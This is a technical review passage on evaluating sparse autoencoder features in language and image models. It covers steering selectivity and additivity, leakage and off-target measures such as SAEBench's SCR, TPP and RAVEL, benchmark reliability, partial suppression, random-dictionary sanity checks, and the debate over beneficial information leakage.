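Independence compares the same target effect with the changes that the other concepts' features cause in the target. Neither score has an upper limit. A score of 1 means that the intended effect equals all the unintended effects combined. The table gives the averages for SAEs trained with a weak (0.1) or strong (0.9) correlation between two concepts.

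| SAE | Correlation | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Every average selectivity is below 1. A selectivity of 0.25 means the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. The other concepts have seven to nine values in total, so each value changes by about half the intended effect. Some individual features did much better, with selectivity as high as 1.29. Stronger correlation in training did not consistently lower selectivity.

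Nor was the choice of features the main problem, since choosing them by gradient did not improve selectivity.

### Additive effects that are not selective

The researchers then steered two features in the same run and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. They used strengths from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's maximum. The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE they tested, even when the two concepts were strongly correlated in training. So the features hardly interacted, although each changed several concepts.

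There is no contradiction here. Suppose one unit of each feature has these effects on the log-odds:

| Steered feature | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Science feature | 4 | 2 |
| Positive feature | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, so γ is zero for both concepts, yet neither feature is selective. A feature has a side effect on another concept whenever its decoder direction has a non-zero inner product with that concept's gradient. An interaction occurs only if that gradient changes when a second feature is added. A completely linear network could therefore have side effects everywhere, but it would have no interactions.

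Selective features can interact, too. For example, two features might affect only whether "science" appears in the output, but if the word appeared only when both were active, their effects would not add.

Additivity makes the side effects of steering predictable. In the example, adding three units of the science feature and subtracting two units of the positive feature changes "science" by 12 − 2 = 10 and "positive" by 6 − 6 = 0. In principle, one could cancel the side effects of a whole set of features this way, if their effects still add at the strengths required.

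It is uncertain how far the additivity extends. The R² was computed over a fifty-fold range of strengths, so most of the variance may come from the difference between gentle and strong steering. If every joint effect fell 10% short of the sum, and the effects were spread evenly around zero, R² would still be about 0.99. The outcome was also a linear readout of the final layer, not the text the model wrote. When Ma and colleagues steered with combinations of 16 directions and measured behaviour, the effects were far from additive. Steering with two features on simple sentences may keep the network in a range where it responds almost linearly, and steering with sixteen may push it out of that range.

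The generated text shows an example of a side effect. Given the prompt "Once upon a time," Gemma-2-2B wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder when steered with the science feature from an SAE trained on uncorrelated concepts. When the feature came from an SAE trained on data where science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the girl had a heart condition and was also brave.

### Steering many features or a few

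Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that steering all of the several features a concept is usually spread over can work worse than steering one. They tried to make the model answer questions from a supplied passage when the passage contradicted what the model learned in training.

An earlier method, SPARE, selects features whose strength at the prompt's last token shares the most information with whether the model follows the passage. It can select more than 50 in a single layer. When Zhang and colleagues steered these features one at a time in layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, most had little effect, but a few each changed more answers than steering the whole set did. In layer 30, the most effective feature ranked fairly low on the correlation measure.

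Interactions between features are one possible reason that steering with many features works less well than steering with a few, but simple addition can also explain it. If 50 perpendicular directions have equal strength and only one affects the answer, adding all 50 has the same effect on the answer as adding that one, but moves the activation about seven times as far (√50 ≈ 7.1). If answers deteriorate once the activation moves too far, the useful direction can be added at only about a seventh of the strength it could have had alone. Features that push the answer the wrong way weaken the effect further.

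Zhang and colleagues' own method strengthens each candidate feature in turn and records which features in the same and later layers gain the most. The features that many others strengthen become the key features. The method then finds the layer where steering a single key feature has the greatest effect, and steers the key features in that layer and earlier layers. For Gemma-2-9B, this left eight features, and steering them together worked better than steering any one alone.

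The table compares the two methods on two datasets. The first pair of columns shows how often the model followed the passage after steering, on questions where it had originally ignored the passage. The second pair covers questions without a conflict, which the models had answered correctly at least 99% of the time before steering.

| Model and dataset | Conflict, SPARE | Conflict, key features | No conflict, SPARE | No conflict, key features |
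|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 68.8% | 72.8% | 88.2% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 48.8% | 50.7% | 84.5% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 69.5% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Macnoise | 55.7% | 63.8% | 82.8% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Macnoise | 54.3% | 58.5% | 82.0% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Macnoise | 43.0% | 75.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% |

The average gain on conflicts is about 10 percentage points, but more than half of it comes from Gemma-2-9B on Macnoise, where Zhang and colleagues say SPARE steered the wrong layers. The reduction in side effects is more consistent. In five of the six cases, SPARE damaged between 11% and 23% of previously correct answers, and the smaller set of features damaged at most 5%. The methods also differ in which layers they steer and how strongly, so the number of features may not be the only cause.

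Some of the key features may not be separate mechanisms. In Gemma-2-9B, the layers next to the main key feature's layer contain features with very similar decoder directions, and adding the key feature's direction at an earlier layer worked about as well as adding it at its usual layer. Steering several of these similar features therefore largely means adding the same direction several times.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that activating several circuits with the same function may bring no further benefit. As in the OR case, once one circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, strengthening a second adds side effects without increasing the intended effect.

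## How leakage and off-target effects are measured

After ablating the features assigned to a concept, researchers can measure four different things:

- how well the other features still predict the concept
- how well the whole activation still predicts it, including the reconstruction error
- how much of the related behaviour remains
- how much other concepts have changed.

Leakage is whatever remains of the concept or behaviour after an ablation, and an off-target effect is any change in other concepts. An ablation can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a single score is rarely enough to tell whether it worked.

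### Four measures that disagree

Suppose again that blue adds a vector u to the activation and square adds a perpendicular vector v, both of length one, and that later layers detect each property when its coordinate is above 0.5. Half of all objects are blue and half are square, independently of each other. The table shows four invented ablations. In the two prediction columns, 50% is chance level.

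| Ablated features | Blue predicted from other features | Blue predicted from whole activation | Blue objects still called blue | Squares no longer called square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", with strength 0.9 instead of 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "Blue", when blue squares have their own feature | 75% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| "Blue" and "blue square" together | 75% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| "Blue", when another token holds a copy of the colour | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

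Ablating the feature with strength 0.9 leaves 0.1u in the reconstruction error. A probe can detect this remainder, but it is too weak to affect the later layers. But if there is a copy of the colour at another token, the later layers still get blue from that copy, even though the ablated activation contains no trace of it.

The middle two rows use a dictionary in which "blue" and "square" are each active only on objects without the other property, and "blue square" has the direction u + v. Ablating only "blue" leaves the colour of blue squares intact, while ablating "blue square" as well removes both their colour and their shape. Any object that still has the square direction is then not blue, so a probe can use the presence of that direction to help predict colour.

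### Old probes and new probes

To test what remains in an activation, a researcher first trains a probe for the concept on intact activations. After the ablation, the researcher can either score this old probe again or train a new one on the ablated activations and test it on separate examples. The share of the concept that remains readable is then

(accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

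An old probe and a new probe can give opposite results when 0.1u remains. The old probe, with a threshold of 0.5, classifies every object as not blue, so the share is 0. The new probe can learn a threshold of 0.05 and classify every object correctly, so the share is 1.

The new probe is the stricter test of removal, but it can overstate what matters to the network because it may rely on a trace that no later layer uses, or on damage to other concepts. The later layers are more like the old probe in that their weights are fixed. Fine-tuning could let them adapt as the new probe does, so the new probe is more relevant when someone might fine-tune the model afterwards.

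### Linear erasure as a reference point

Linear concept erasure removes everything that a linear probe could use. It shows what a complete removal of this kind would do, and researchers can compare a feature ablation with it. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, a method that does this while changing the activations as little as possible. For an on-off concept, let δ be the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The erased activation is

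x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

This makes the two averages equal. A linear probe trained with a standard loss then can't reach a lower loss than one that gives the same output for every activation. In the example above, δ is u, so erasure sets every object's blue coordinate to 0.5 and leaves its shape unchanged.

If erasure at one layer stops a behaviour but ablating the chosen features does not, the features do not capture all of the concept's linear content. If neither stops it, the model may be using another layer or token position, or reading the concept nonlinearly.

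A nonlinear probe can detect a concept that linear erasure misses because two groups of activations can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. For example, an activation might take the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, with a concept present when the two signs differ (an XOR). The average is (0, 0) whether or not the concept is present, so linear erasure has nothing to remove. But the product of the two coordinates is −1 when the concept is present and 1 when it is absent, so a probe that can multiply them is always right.

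The same can happen with a concept that does have its own direction. Whether a statement is true depends on whether it contains "not" and whether the claim without "not" is true. Erasing the direction for "true" can leave the representations of both in place, and a later layer with a suitable nonlinearity could use them to recompute whether the statement is true.

### Ablation scores in SAEBench

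Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, introduced two scores that use zero ablation. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on biased data, such as only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns gender along with profession.
2. Find the N features most associated with gender and set them to zero.
3. Measure how accurately the same classifier now identifies the profession when gender no longer gives it away.

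The score compares three accuracies, which *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

A_biased is the classifier's accuracy before the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If the ablation raises the classifier's accuracy from 60% to 75% and the probe reaches 95%, the score is 15/35, or 0.43.

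Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with several classes, such as different professions, and trains a probe for each. It then ablates the N features most relevant to one class and compares the damage:

TPP = average drop for the class's own probe − average drop for the other probes

Karvonen and colleagues argue that ablation is a stricter test than steering of whether researchers have isolated a concept. Steering can change a behaviour through a few of the features that represent a concept, but ablation removes the concept's influence only if they have found all of those features.

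SCR and TPP both reuse probes trained before the ablation, so they can miss traces of a concept that a newly trained probe would find. SCR also applies its classifier to the SAE's output, so it misses any information in the reconstruction error. Both scores are computed without running the model's later layers, so they don't measure behaviour. A TPP score near zero can mean either that the ablation reduced no probe's accuracy or that it reduced every probe's accuracy equally.

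### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

RAVEL, which is also part of SAEBench, does run the model. Suppose a researcher wants the model to place Paris in Japan but still associate it with the French language. The researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and trains a mask that selects which feature strengths to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoded result replaces the activation at "Paris", and the model completes prompts about the city. The cause score measures how often the country changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average.

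The useful range of the average of the cause and isolation scores starts at 0.5, not zero. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, and replacing the whole representation of Paris with that of Tokyo scores 1 on cause and 0 on isolation, so both average 0.5. For one SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736, which average 0.717.

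RAVEL measures control and off-target effects but gives little information about leakage. The model may answer "Japan" even when much of the information about France remains, as long as Japan scores higher. RAVEL also tests only the attributes on its list.

### How reliable the benchmark scores are

Chanin (2026) measured how much these scores vary by chance in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level.

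| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 50 features, a single comparison between two SAEs means little unless their TPP scores differ by almost as much as the average score. RAVEL's overall score looks far more stable than its cause score. The overall score is the average of cause and isolation, so when cause rises from one run to the next, isolation must fall by about as much. The balance between changing the target attribute and leaving the others unchanged seems to differ between runs, so papers should report both scores.

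Chanin also found that, with 500 features, SCR and TPP got worse as SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens. This alone doesn't discredit the metrics, because training might spread concepts over more features. But in artificial data with known concepts, SCR with many features was higher for SAEs that had recovered the concepts less well. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

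This weakens part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, which had the best SCR and TPP scores in SAEBench, but they also led on RAVEL and absorption.

### Comparison with supervised dictionaries

A poor score may mean that the SAE is bad, or that no dictionary could do better on the task. To tell these apart, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary from labelled concepts and compared SAEs against it. They studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where each prompt has three known attributes: the name the model should give, the repeated name, and the order of the names.

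The supervised direction for an attribute value, such as "the right name is John", is the average activation over prompts with that value minus the overall average. The reconstruction is the overall average plus one direction per attribute. This sum has no interaction terms, so anything specific to a combination of attributes becomes part of the reconstruction error.

One of their tests measures leakage into the reconstruction error directly. It replaces each activation with the average activation plus the error, which removes everything the dictionary reconstructs about the particular prompt. With L as the model's preference for the right name, the score is

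necessity = 1 − |L_error − L_average| / |L_intact − L_average|

L_average is the preference when the average alone replaces the activation, and L_error is the preference when the average plus the error replaces it. Suppose L is 3.3 in the intact model, 0.3 with the average alone and 0.9 with the average plus the error. The necessity score is then 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8, and the error on its own preserves a fifth of the effect.

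Another test edits an attribute by subtracting one direction and adding another. An edit counts as accurate if the model predicts the same next token as it does with an activation from a prompt that really has the new value. For SAEs, the researchers allowed one feature to be removed and one added. They also measured how much of the reconstruction the removed feature accounted for:

weight of feature i = zᵢdᵢ · (x̂ − b′) / |x̂ − b′|²

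The weights of all active features add up to 1. Without a check on the weight of the removed features, a dictionary of composed features could score perfectly. Swapping "blue square" for "red square" changes the colour as intended, but it replaces the whole object, so the removed feature has a weight of 1.

Basic SAEs trained on the task's own prompts reconstructed what the model needed but were much worse than the supervised dictionary for editing. TopK and gated SAEs trained on the same prompts came close to the supervised dictionary. Basic SAEs trained on general web text did poorly at both reconstruction and editing. The method requires knowing the right attributes beforehand, and so far it has worked mainly on prompts with a fixed template.

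### Separability and partial suppression

The ablations so far switch a feature off completely, even if it is also active for other concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, point out that such a feature may have different typical strengths for different concepts. Their separability score measures how distinct these are. For k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of a feature's strength on text with concept i, M the average of these distributions, and H the entropy in bits. The score for the feature is

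√([H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(f_k))/k] / log₂k)

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Averaged over all units, it was between 0.31 and 0.41 for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B on five datasets, and between 0.45 and 0.71 for an SAE with about 65,000 features. Part of this gap may come from sparsity, because a feature that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, even if it is active very rarely.

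Their suppression method uses the same distributions. If P(c | z) is the probability that a strength z came from the target concept c, the method replaces z with

[1 − P(c | z)] z

as long as z is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that concept. For example, if z is 8 and the probability is 0.75, the new strength is 2.

The table compares this partial suppression with setting the most active features for a concept to zero. Selectivity is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. The SAE averaged 93 active features per token.

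| Dataset | Selectivity, partial, neurons | Selectivity, partial, SAE | Selectivity, zeroing, SAE | Perplexity increase, partial, SAE | Perplexity increase, zeroing, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 1.71 |
| News topics | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 4.76 |
| Emotions | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 5.46 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 3.89 |
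| Named entities | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 3.05 |

Partial suppression was about as selective as zeroing, or more so, and did much less damage to the model's general predictions. Some of this damage doesn't show up in the selectivity score, which is the drop on the target minus the drop elsewhere. A drop of 60 points on the target and none elsewhere gets the same score as a drop of 90 on the target and 30 everywhere else. On news topics, the two methods were equally selective, but zeroing raised perplexity about twenty times as much as partial suppression did.

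Separability correlated with selectivity at 0.77 for partial suppression methods and 0.66 for zeroing. These figures pool neurons with SAE features, so they may partly reflect general differences between neurons and features. Partial suppression is designed to leave ambiguous activation strengths mostly unchanged, which should limit side effects but leaves more of the concept for a new probe to find.

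### Entangled concepts in image models

Off-target effects are visible in the output of image generators. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, looked for features they could suppress to remove a concept from SDXL-Turbo's images. Suppressing one feature removed nudity, but none of the five most active features for "church" completely removed the church when suppressed alone. Stronger suppression removed more of a concept but could distort the image or harm unrelated content.

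The usual measure is a classifier that checks for the unwanted concept, and it can't detect off-target effects. If suppressing nudity also removed the person, the image would still count as a success, so a second check has to confirm that the person is still there. Xiahou and colleagues also found that people could see quite different amounts of the concept in images with similar classifier results.

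They therefore propose an internal score. It compares the most active SAE features before and after the removal, using r for the share that stays the same:

score = [(1 − r with the concept) + r without the concept] / 2

As with RAVEL, a method that changes nothing scores 0.5. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the score may favour SAE-based methods. The score also can't detect a concept that survives outside the dictionary.

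### Random features and random dictionaries

Matched random features, like those in Hoang and colleagues' tests of in-context learning, show whether the choice of features within a dictionary matters, but not whether training the dictionary was necessary.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. They froze the decoder directions in one version and the encoder in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, with explained variance for JumpReLU SAEs with 160 active features and RAVEL scores for BatchTopK SAEs.

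| Dictionary | Explained variance | RAVEL, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that RAVEL can't distinguish learned features from random ones. The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the soft-frozen dictionary can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that training has found, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

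The fully frozen decoder is the fairer test, and it does clearly worse than the trained one on RAVEL. Its score exceeds 0.5 by roughly a third to a half as much as the trained SAE's does. That is still a lot for random directions, so a RAVEL score of 0.6 is little evidence of meaningful features. Single-feature probing is even worse at distinguishing the two. With 225 active features, the frozen decoder and the trained SAE both reached an accuracy of 0.70.

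Makelov and colleagues also tried a frozen decoder, which was significantly worse for editing. Their test allowed removing only one feature and adding one, while RAVEL's mask can copy many at once. Enough random directions could probably be combined through a mask into a useful edit, so limiting the number of features makes the test harder to pass by chance.

### Massive activations and hidden error

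The extremely large activation values that distort rankings of features by ablation damage can also make a dictionary look more complete than it is, as Delisle and Tan show. If a share w of the variance lies along one dominant direction, and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share elsewhere ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. An ablation could therefore leave more behind in the reconstruction error than the first figure suggests.

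Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error elsewhere by 33.9% in this model, but by less than 5% in the others tested. Random controls also need care, because about 1% of the features combine to rebuild the dominant direction, and in some models ablating these features caused dozens of times their share of the total damage. If a control set happens to include one of them, the chosen features can look unimportant.

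### Well-placed features that never activate

Many studies count a concept as recovered if some decoder direction has high cosine similarity to it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such features have a causal effect in a toy model that stores 22 concepts in eight dimensions. Bal matched each concept to its closest decoder direction, presented the concept alone, and ablated the matched feature.

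In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.9, but two of the matched features, both with a cosine above 0.999, were never active when their concept was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of the 18 matches with a cosine of at least 0.9 were never active when their concept was present. The paper's headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and includes all 22 closest matches in the poor SAE, even those below 0.9.

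The two cases in the good SAE arise because the toy model stores some pairs of concepts as opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each such pair. The SAE's encoder produces only positive strengths, so the feature is active for one concept and never for the other. Ablating the feature therefore doesn't affect the second concept, which other features or the error must represent. However, subtracting the feature's direction strengthens the second concept very selectively. A feature can therefore work for steering a concept even if it is useless for monitoring or ablating it.

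Bal also measured off-target effects by dividing the change in the target concept by the average change in the others. The median ratio was about 134 in the good toy SAE. In a public SAE for GPT-2 small it was 1.6, so ablation affected the intended concept only slightly more than the others. The GPT-2 figure covers only the seven of 83 concepts that passed a much lower cosine threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matched features was never active.

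### Whether some leakage is useful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should not try to eliminate all leakage. The paper is about models that first predict named concepts, such as "black wings", and then use them to predict an answer, such as a bird's species. In these models, leakage is information in the concept representations beyond the concepts themselves.

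The argument is that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that may use only "fur" and "stripes" can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is missing from the list. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- The extra information makes up for what the listed concepts leave out.
- The information about each listed concept stays in a known part of the representation, so that a person can change it there.

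In a test on bird species with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 extra unlabelled units was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting the concepts by hand also improved the larger model's answers, but only because its training had included examples with all the concepts set to their true values. Without that training, corrections had little effect on some leaky models.

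Critics of leakage argue that it makes the effects of such corrections unpredictable and prevents a person reading the concepts from reconstructing how the model reached its answer. They also warn that the leaked information may include misleading shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concern about shortcuts is legitimate, but replies that an incomplete list of concepts prevents a full explanation with or without leakage.

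For sparse dictionaries, the argument justifies keeping the reconstruction error, which contains much that the model needs but the features omit. It does not extend to leaving traces of a concept outside its assigned features, because that violates the second condition. The remedy is also hard to apply to SAEs. Espinosa Zarlenga's models were rewarded during training for responding to changes in the right place, whereas an SAE is fitted to a network that has already been trained, and nothing made that network's later layers rely on the SAE's features.
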